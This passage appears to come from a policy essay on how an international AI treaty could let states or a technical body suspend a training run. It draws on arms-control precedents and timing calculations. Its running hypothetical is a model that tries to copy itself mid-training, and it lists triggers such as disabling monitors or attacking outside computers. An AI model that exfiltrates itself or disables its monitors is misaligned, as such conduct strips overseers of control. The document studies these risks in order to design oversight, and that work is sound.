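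A challenge inspection lets a state look at another's activity but not stop it, so it is a milder power than suspension. If states have been unwilling to use even this, B may well hesitate to halt A's most valuable training run. B's officials might be more willing if they thought the finished model could escape control within weeks, since a state that suspects another of hiding old chemical weapons usually has more time to act.

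### Consent that the United States can suspend

The nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Japan is probably the closest in structure to a compute agreement. It covers reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, so the United States keeps a say in what Japan does with fuel of American origin.

Under an earlier agreement, Japan could not reprocess such fuel without American consent. In 1977 Japan was ready to start its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, when President Carter's administration objected that the technology would help nuclear weapons spread. After months of argument, the two governments agreed to let the plant handle up to 99 tonnes of fuel over two years. Japan had invested heavily in a plant it could not start without American permission, and it did not want to repeat the experience.

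The agreement that took effect in July 1988 therefore gave consent in advance, for 30 years, to reprocessing at listed plants. In return, either government can suspend all or part of its consent to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its own national security. It can do so only in exceptional cases, such as a serious breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or withdrawal from it. The governments must consult first, leave the decision to the highest level of government, and keep any suspension as narrow and short as they can.

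The United States used its power of prior consent to hold up one Japanese plant, then gave up case-by-case approval once it had a right to suspend. No American government seems ever to have used that right, although Japan now owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The nuclear agreement with Japan renewed automatically in 2018. The case gives some support to the idea that a right to stop an activity later makes it easier to approve at the start.

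The phrase "threat to national security" is broad enough for a hostile government to abuse, and no neutral body reviews the decision to suspend. But the United States has had little reason to abuse it, because Japan is an ally that American forces defend, and because delays to Japan's main reprocessing plant, at Rokkasho, left much less activity to suspend than the negotiators expected. Neither reason would reassure A about B.

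### A suspension that the treaty did not provide for

New START let the United States or Russia withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but the treaty had no clause on suspension. President Putin still announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending it.

Putin's reasons for suspending New START had more to do with the war in Ukraine than with the treaty's limits. He said that the West wanted to defeat Russia and had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, so it was absurd to let American inspectors visit them. The Russian foreign ministry added legal arguments, claiming that the United States had broken the treaty and that circumstances had fundamentally changed. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld American data and notifications as a countermeasure.

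Russia promised to keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, and as far as American officials could tell, it roughly did. But they now had to judge this mainly from satellite and other intelligence, until the treaty expired in February 2026.

Russia released itself from its duty to be inspected, without needing a clause or anyone's agreement, but it did not stop any American activity. If B stopped one of A's runs, A could respond in the same way: "suspend" the agreement, send the inspectors home and promise to respect the FLOP limits. B would then know less about A's training than it did before it objected.

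### When one party's breach frees the others

General treaty law, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, has a rule on suspension that applies when an agreement doesn't include its own. China and Russia are parties to the Convention. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though American governments accept much of it as customary law. Article 60 covers a "material breach", which means either repudiating the treaty in a way the Convention does not allow or violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose.

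If a treaty has two parties and one commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. With more parties, the rule depends on who is acting:

- All the other parties, if they are unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everybody.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
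- Any party except the offender may suspend its own obligations altogether if the breach radically changes everybody's position.

Lawyers' usual example for the last rule is a disarmament treaty. If one state secretly rearms, every other member is less safe and may not want to stay disarmed. The rule would probably cover a compute agreement too, since a large secret training run by one party would affect all the others.

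But Article 60 only lets a state suspend the treaty. If state A breaks a compute agreement, state B may stop observing its own limits and start a forbidden training run, though it gains no right to halt A's. In February 2019, the United States suspended its obligations under the treaty that banned American and Russian land-based intermediate-range missiles, because of a Russian missile that it considered illegal. Russia suspended its own obligations in reply, and the treaty ended six months later, leaving both countries free to build the missiles it had banned.

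Article 60 would not apply to the copying attempt, because A had permission for the run and broke no rule. B also could not rely on a breach that it only expected. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered a treaty under which Hungary and Czechoslovakia were to build dams on the Danube. Hungary had ended it in May 1992, while Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river. The Court held that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia breached the treaty only when it diverted the water that October. By the same reasoning, B might have to wait until A's run had passed the FLOP limit.

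The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires three months' notice before a state suspends a treaty, except in cases of special urgency. This gives negotiators a strong reason to write their own clause, and any provision in the treaty that deals with breach takes precedence over Article 60 of the Convention.

States can also try to withdraw under Article 62, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances, but courts read it narrowly. Finke finds it hard to predict what would justify invoking it in an AI agreement, but suggests that one likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

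### The quarrel over the veto in 1946

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the UN with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and license the harmless ones. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs, which no other country then had.

Baruch insisted on swift punishment for any state that broke the rules. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted there, replied that every country should first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. It also refused to give up its veto over punishment. Late in the year Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov accepted that no state needed a veto over the inspectors' daily work, but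 he made no further concession.

On 30 December the Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Some of the Americans who drafted the earlier report behind Baruch's plan thought he was fighting over the wrong issue. Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, saw little point in a voting rule on punishment, since no vote would make a great power submit without a war. The earlier report relied on warning. If a state seized the authority's plants, everyone would know at once and have perhaps a year to respond before that state had many bombs.

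The plan faced other obstacles, which may have mattered more than the veto. Stalin wanted a bomb, and the plan would have let the Americans keep theirs until the last stage. Still, an AI negotiation would probably face a similar dispute over the veto. The United States, then in the lead, proposed enforcement that nobody could block, and the Soviet Union believed that American allies would control it. Acheson's alternative is harder to apply to AI, because a training run may have only a month left when the warning comes.

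### Abuse, disuse and the limits of the comparison

On this record, governments leave a power to stop others unused more often than they abuse it. They have not used the challenge inspection in 29 years or the Japanese suspension clause in 38. The Europeans did not trigger the snapback until it was about to expire. The two worst uses came from governments with little left to lose under their agreements. The United States had already left the Iran deal when it tried to trigger the snapback, and Russia was at war with a country that the United States was arming.

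A power may influence how states behave even if it is never used. Japan might have managed its plutonium less carefully if Washington could not have suspended its consent, and the Cairo agreement suggests that Iran took the European threat seriously. Nobody can count the breaches that fear of an inspection prevented. In Syria, however, the possibility of a challenge inspection did not deter chemical attacks.

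The procedures in these treaties would mostly have been too slow for A and B.

| Procedure | Minimum delay | Effect on a run with a month left |
|---|---|---|
| Iran snapback | 30 days from the notice, after a dispute procedure of about five weeks | None in time |
| Challenge inspection | 12 hours' warning, then up to 108 hours before access | Inspectors see the run but cannot stop it |
| Suspension of consent, US-Japan agreement | No fixed period, but the governments consult first | Could stop it |
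| Suspension for breach, Vienna Convention | Three months, unless specially urgent | Frees B from its own limits |
| Withdrawal from New START | Three months | None in time |

Speed also affects a state's willingness to act. A state that has months to decide can collect evidence, win over allies and try milder steps first. The Europeans did all this, and by the time of the vote only four Council members opposed them. B would have to act within days, on one doubtful test, and could expect to be as isolated as the United States was in 2020, even if B were right.

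In none of these cases did one great power stop a major project of another. Iran is far weaker than the states that reimposed sanctions on it, and Japan depends on American protection. Rivals of equal strength have hardly ever granted each other such powers, so the lack of examples is little evidence that they would never use them.

The bigger difference is that nobody profited from stopping these activities. France does not gain a market when Iran stops enriching uranium, but B's developers would gain from a halt to A's best run. Governments behave very differently when a halt helps their own companies. World Trade Organization rules, for example, let a country put extra duties on imports that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, if those imports injure its own producers. The importing country decides for itself whether this has happened, subject to later review. Members have opened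 more than 6,000 anti-dumping investigations since 1995, and economists have long complained that many simply protect domestic firms from competition.

Suspending an AI training run, like requesting a challenge inspection, would mean accusing a powerful state of something serious, which governments avoid. It would also hold back a competitor, as an anti-dumping duty does. The weapons treaties therefore probably understate the risk of abuse, particularly for short stops that a government could present as routine.

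## What a suspension clause has to settle

Most of the treaty procedures above would be too slow to stop a training run, and the record of anti-dumping duties suggests that governments would overuse a power they could exercise quickly and without consequences for themselves. A suspension clause has to take effect before the run ends without becoming an effective way to hold back a competitor. These aims conflict in almost every term of the clause, because whatever helps an honest government act quickly also helps a dishonest one.

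### How little time there may be

A's run had a month left when the model tried to copy itself, but a smaller run could be over within a week. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than the 16-bit kind, and work at half their theoretical peak. At that speed, 1,024 chips would complete a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP in

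7.3 × 50 ÷ 64 ≈ 5.7 days

since the run is 50 times larger and there are 64 times as many chips. This is half the maximum size under MIRI's drafts. At the rental price used earlier, the run would cost about $280,000, which a medium-sized company could easily afford. At the slower speed assumed for Llama 3.1, it would take two weeks, still well short of a 30-day review.

The table shows how much of the 5.7-day run would be complete at each deadline in the November draft if the clock started when training did.

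| Deadline | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|
| 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection | 18% |
| 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint | 26% |
| 5 days to explain | 88% |
| 14 days' notice before moving chips | All of it |
| 30 days before an emergency change to the FLOP limits needs Council approval | All of it |

Usually the clock would start later. If the developer first tests a checkpoint halfway through, only 68 hours remain.

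The same run would take less than nine hours on 16,000 chips, which is too little time to expect any government to act. The November draft already lets the technical body limit how fast chips operate, so that it can tell permitted work from prohibited work. An agreement could use the same power to give every supervised run a minimum length of, say, five days.

### Trigger

Some triggers are clear breaches, such as a run exceeding its declared FLOP or a developer refusing to hand over a checkpoint. Under the November draft, the technical body approves a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance, so any other change would also be a breach. Inspectors can establish all of these breaches from records.

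The copying attempt broke no rule, so the clause also needs a list of dangerous behaviours, such as a model copying itself, disabling its monitors or attacking outside computers. Finke considers limits based on abilities like these but notes that nobody has defined levels of ability that a determined developer couldn't get round. He also observes that the conditions for relaxing an agreement's limits tend to be less accurate when they are easy to verify. Triggers have the same problem, because a developer can train a model to pass a precisely defined test, while a hostile government can apply a vague word like "worrisome" to almost anything.

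A clause could allow suspension for either a breach or an alarming behaviour. A breach would justify a stop until the developer corrected it, but an alarming behaviour would justify only a short stop while someone else repeated the test.

Repeating the test also protects against sabotage. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep AI limits in force could cause an incident on purpose. B's agents could similarly tamper with a test in A's laboratory to make the model fail.

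### Evidence

B should need little evidence to stop a run for a few days and much more to keep it stopped. At first B may have only one test result, and the run could finish before it gets a second. After ten days with access to the checkpoint, B has had time to run more tests.

"Credible evidence" would be a reasonable standard for the first suspension order. The November draft requires it before a state may attack a data centre, and it would be odd to require stronger evidence to pause a training run.

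The draft is stricter about a missile strike than about a suspension. A state that takes such action must publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies the activities and equipment it is targeting, sets conditions for stopping, and promises to stop once they are met. The technical body can pause a run without any statement. If the clause required the same four items in a suspension notice, B would need perhaps an hour to write them, and A would know what it had to fix.

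B's first notice could rest on secret evidence, but for a renewal B should have to show evidence to A or the inspectors. B could then use a spy's report to get a few days' access to the checkpoint and test it openly.

### Scope

The pause in MIRI's draft can cover one run or a "class" of runs, which the draft doesn't define. A class could be all runs that use the method behind the alarming behaviour, which would have a technical justification. It could also be all of A's runs above 10²³ FLOP, which would amount to a blockade. A technical body could reasonably have the power to stop a class, because its order would bind every country. A party that can order a pause alone should have to name a single run.

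An order can also be too narrow. If it covers only the current job, the developer can load the latest checkpoint and call the rest of the training a new run. Halfway through the 5.7-day run, the developer could split the remaining 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP into about 25 runs of 10²² FLOP, the size below which the November draft allows training without oversight. The order should therefore cover all further training of the model, however the developer divides it.

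A suspension clause should cover running the model as well as training it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

### Time to comply

An operator can save a checkpoint and halt a run within minutes. A two-hour limit would be generous if each country has an office open day and night with the legal power to give the order. If A had 36 hours, as it does to acknowledge a complaint, the 1,024 chips could perform another 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which exceeds the draft's limit on further training of existing models.

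Copying a model is even faster than training it. The parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and a connection of 25 gigabits a second could transfer that out of the building in under six minutes. The ban on moving the model should therefore start when A receives the notice, not when the run stops.

### Proof of compliance

The simplest way to prove that chips are not doing prohibited work is to switch them off while inspectors watch. The November draft requires this whenever the technical body has no better way to rule out such work. Barnett treats it as a last resort, because the owner can't use the chips for permitted work either. For 1,024 chips, the loss is about $49,000 a day in rent, but switching off a data centre that serves millions of people would be much harder to justify.

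A gentler method is to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs far more bandwidth than running a finished model, so chips on slow connections could still run models for customers but could not train a large one efficiently. A could switch the chips off immediately, then turn them back on for other work once the inspectors had checked the cables.

Neither method proves that nobody is training a copy elsewhere. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the model across many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The developer is the most likely to steal a copy, since it has the easiest access to the hardware. A clause requiring deletion would therefore give B little assurance, and it would turn a suspension into a revocation. A better clause would require registering and sealing the known checkpoints, which A will need if the run resumes.

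### Duration

A suspension can lapse on a set date unless the holder of the power renews it, or it can last until somebody approves resumption. The November draft contains both rules and puts the time limit on the broader power. An emergency change to every member's FLOP limits lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, but a pause of a single run has no end date.

These rules could also interact badly. Suppose the Director-General lowered the upper limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP halfway through the 5.7-day run. The run would now be too large, and the draft requires a member that discovers such a run to halt it until the technical body lets it resume. If the Council did nothing, the old limit would return after 30 days, but it is unclear whether the run could then restart without approval, so a temporary rule might stop it permanently.

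The choice of default matters most when the evidence is still ambiguous on the expiry date. If the repaired test has cleared the model, an honest holder will let the run resume under either default. If the test has confirmed the danger, the holder can renew the order. But when nobody is sure, the run resumes if the order lapses by default and stays stopped if the order continues by default.

If a suspension order lapses after a set time, A may simply wait it out. In a ten-day suspension, for example, A's officials might take nine days to produce the checkpoint. The clause can prevent this by counting only the days on which B has full access. Finke makes a similar point about agreements with a fixed end date. Developers who expect no renewal can use the remaining time to prepare for faster work, and opponents of the limits know when to lobby.

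A suspension order that lasts until the run is approved to resume is acceptable for a breach, because the developer can end the suspension by correcting the breach. It is too harsh when a breach is only suspected, because a rival could prolong the suspension by doing nothing.

Ten days may be too short for a difficult case. OpenAI took 11 days to fix its systems in September 2026, and Anthropic's summer pause lasted several weeks. A single longer renewal, based on new evidence, would allow for such cases.

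### Review

The suspension has to stay in force during review. If an appeal let the run restart, the 5.7-day run could finish before the ruling, so A would appeal every time.

In a first review, within about three days, reviewers should decide only whether the holder had a reasonable basis for the order when it acted. A later review can cover whether that basis still holds after the new tests. If reviewers had to decide at once whether the model was safe, they would either take too long or guess.

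They should also be able to find that a holder has misused the power. The November draft allows complaints about the misuse of military and other protective measures, with penalties ranging from extra monitoring to sanctions. A suspension clause could use the same procedure, though B's motive would usually be hard to prove.

### Resumption

The original notice should set the conditions for resuming the run, so that B can't invent new ones each time A meets the old ones. But the conditions must require more than passing the test the model failed, because the developer could train the model to pass it.

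Even a demanding test can miss weaknesses. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When its makers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. A ten-day suspension leaves time for a similar open challenge, though A would have to let strangers use an unfinished model.

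A better condition would ask the developer to explain what caused the behaviour and then have inspectors run a test the developer had not seen. If A's officials were right about the copying attempt, the developer would explain that the instructions had encouraged copying and that the model would not try it without them. The run could then resume with more frequent checks.

### Compensation

Ten days' rent on idle chips costs about $490,000 for the smaller run and $7.7 million for one using 16,000 chips. MIRI's pause clause provides no compensation for the developer. That seems unfair to a company that has broken no rule, and the suspending state or a common fund could easily afford to cover the rent.

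Payment on this scale would not deter abuse. If delaying A's best run by ten days were worth $500 million to B's companies, B could easily justify paying $7.7 million. A much larger payment would deter abuse, but it would also deter B from suspending runs for honest reasons, particularly if B were the poorer country. It is better to base compensation on what is fair to the developer and use some other term to discourage abuse.

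### Halting a comparable run

The most promising such term is the reciprocal halt, under which B has to stop a run of its own when it suspends one of A's, but its value depends on which run counts as comparable. If B can choose, it will offer a run it was about to abandon, but if A can choose, it will pick B's most valuable run, and B may then keep quiet about a real danger. The agreement could instead match runs by FLOP per day, so that an order against A's largest run also stops B's largest.

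B should have to power off the chips as well as stop the run, because otherwise it could move them to another run the next morning. The same rule should apply to A. If B has no comparable run, it could power off an equal amount of computing capacity. B would lose less this way than by losing a valuable run, so a country that was far behind would still have some temptation to use the power to suspend.

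### What a halt leaves behind

After ten days, A can resume from the saved checkpoint in much the same position as before. A year-long halt of a whole class of runs is different, because developers can keep buying chips and researchers can keep improving their methods.

Forethought criticizes Plan A for letting computing power build up while the deal holds back progress in software. In that scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, AI systems that could improve their own software would have all these chips to use. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make this self-improvement, or "intelligence explosion", about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without this growth would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

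A long suspension can make the next one harder to order in time, because the stock of chips could keep growing during the halt. At the scenario's growth rate for 2030 to 2033, the stock would grow by about 5% in ten days and 14% in thirty, and multiply by five in a year. A developer whose own stock grew at the same rate could then complete the 5.7-day run in about 27 hours. If algorithms also became three times as efficient, the yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, training an equally capable model would take nine hours.

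Forethought prefers to begin by restricting chips and letting software advance slowly, but isn't sure this is safer, because more computing power could let developers use large models whose reasoning people can read instead of smaller, more opaque ones. How much the growing stock of chips matters also depends on the initial risk that racing would be fatal. Someone who thinks racing would almost certainly be fatal has little to lose from a faster race later, but for someone who puts the risk at 10%, the larger stock could make a failed halt much worse than no halt.

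A suspension clause can deal with part of this. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the Executive Council may cap yearly AI chip production to prevent stockpiling. A halt of more than a few months could trigger such a cap automatically, but a cap would be excessive for a ten-day stop.

A halt can also change who is ahead. If a ten-day stop delayed the whole American frontier by ten days, it would use up about 5% of a seven-month lead over Chinese developers. Six consecutive 30-day stops would use up most of that lead. These are upper limits, since the other American laboratories would carry on, but they are large enough that the leading country would care more about renewals than about the first order.

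Even a halt that binds both sides can favour one of them. In Plan A, the American share of the world's computing power falls from 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. The United States would go from having ten times as much computing power as China to less than twice as much, without either country cheating. Before agreeing to a long halt, Washington would want to know what China could build during it.

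### Withdrawal

Article XV of MIRI's September 2025 draft (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. This gives inspectors time to confirm that the state can't start a dangerous project. Before leaving, the state must give up or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making more. Other states may still use force against it after it withdraws if it tries to build superintelligence.

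Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal because he worries about countries outside the agreement. Such a country might have acquired enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and be starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member with a longer notice period might lose its lead before it was free to respond. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

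His argument is persuasive if members can leave with their chips. Under MIRI's rules they can't, so a shorter notice period would not help them respond to an outsider. But neither the United States nor China seems likely to dismantle its AI industry in order to leave, and a government determined to leave would probably ignore that requirement.

A state cannot escape a short suspension by withdrawing from the agreement, provided that it remains bound during the notice period. With a four-month notice period, a ten-day or even a 30-day stop would end long before A was free to leave. If the stop were indefinite, A could give notice and wait, so the notice period is in effect the longest suspension an unwilling state has to accept.

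The clause could close this route by keeping a state bound until any suspension on its territory ends. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a partial precedent because, as Finke notes, it keeps a state at war bound until the conflict is over. However, no nuclear power has joined that treaty. If a suspension could last indefinitely, B could also use the rule to keep A in the agreement indefinitely, so the rule is tolerable only if suspensions expire.

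A could still make B lift the order early by threatening to withdraw. Scher and colleagues mention shared kill switches and chip licences as ways to make withdrawal harder. These measures would weaken A's threat but give B a stronger one.

### Two sample clauses

A clause for a unilateral holder could read:

> A Party may suspend an approved training run on another Party's territory if it has credible evidence of a listed dangerous behaviour. Its notice shall identify the run, describe the evidence and state what would end the suspension. On receiving the notice, the host shall prevent any copying of the model, stop all training and use of it within two hours, and give inspectors full access within 24 hours. Within the same two hours, the suspending Party shall stop its own run closest in daily FLOP to the suspended run. Both Parties shall power off the chips, and the suspending Party shall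 pay the rent on the host's idle chips. The suspension lapses after ten days of full access. The suspending Party may renew it once, for 20 days, if it shares new evidence with the host. A notice of withdrawal does not end a suspension.

One for an international body could read:

> 1. The Director-General may suspend a training run, or all runs that use the same method, for a breach of the approval or a listed dangerous behaviour. The Director-General shall give reasons in the order and state what would end the suspension.
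> 2. Each host shall prevent copying at once, stop all training and use of the models within two hours, and give inspectors full access within 24 hours.
> 3. Three reviewers from countries without an affected run shall decide within 72 hours whether the order was justified. The suspension continues during the review, and no member may veto it.
> 4. A suspension for a breach lasts until the developer corrects it. Any other suspension lapses after ten days of full access unless the reviewers extend it, for up to 30 days at a time.
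> 5. If the reviewers find the order unjustified, the suspension ends and the technical body shall pay the rent on the idle chips.

Suppose the developer of the 5.7-day run tests a checkpoint at hour 68, halfway through, and the model tries to copy itself. Under the unilateral clause, the result might take six hours to reach B, whose officials might need 12 more to decide. A then has two hours to comply. The run stops at hour 88, 64% complete with 49 hours left. If A gives full access at once and B finds nothing more, the run resumes ten days later and finishes on day 16 instead of day six.

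That would give B's scientists time to repeat the test. If B acted cynically, it would gain ten days but lose ten days on its own run, so it would have little reason to use the power this way against an equal. But once the order lapsed, B could send a new notice about the same copying attempt, so the clause should allow only one suspension for each piece of evidence.

The technical body would probably be quicker, because its inspectors could see the result as soon as the developer did. If the Director-General took six hours and the host took two, the run would stop at hour 76. The reviewers might not rule until hour 148, about 11 hours after the run would otherwise have ended, so the order works only because it stays in force during the review. This clause also has a gap, because the reviewers can extend a suspension any number of times, and a cautious panel might never let the run finish.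 Each extension after the first should require new evidence.

Both clauses fail if the alarm comes too late. The unilateral procedure takes 20 hours from test to stop, so it can't interrupt the run if the test happens after about hour 117. For the technical body, the cutoff is about hour 129.

A planned 24-hour stop when each supervised run is three-quarters complete would help by letting all parties test the checkpoint. It would add 18% to the length of the 5.7-day run but little more than 1% to a ten-week run. No party would have to accuse another to get the stop, and B would have time to complete its 20-hour procedure. A problem could still arise in the last quarter, too late for either clause to stop the training, so the holder should also have the power to freeze a finished model.
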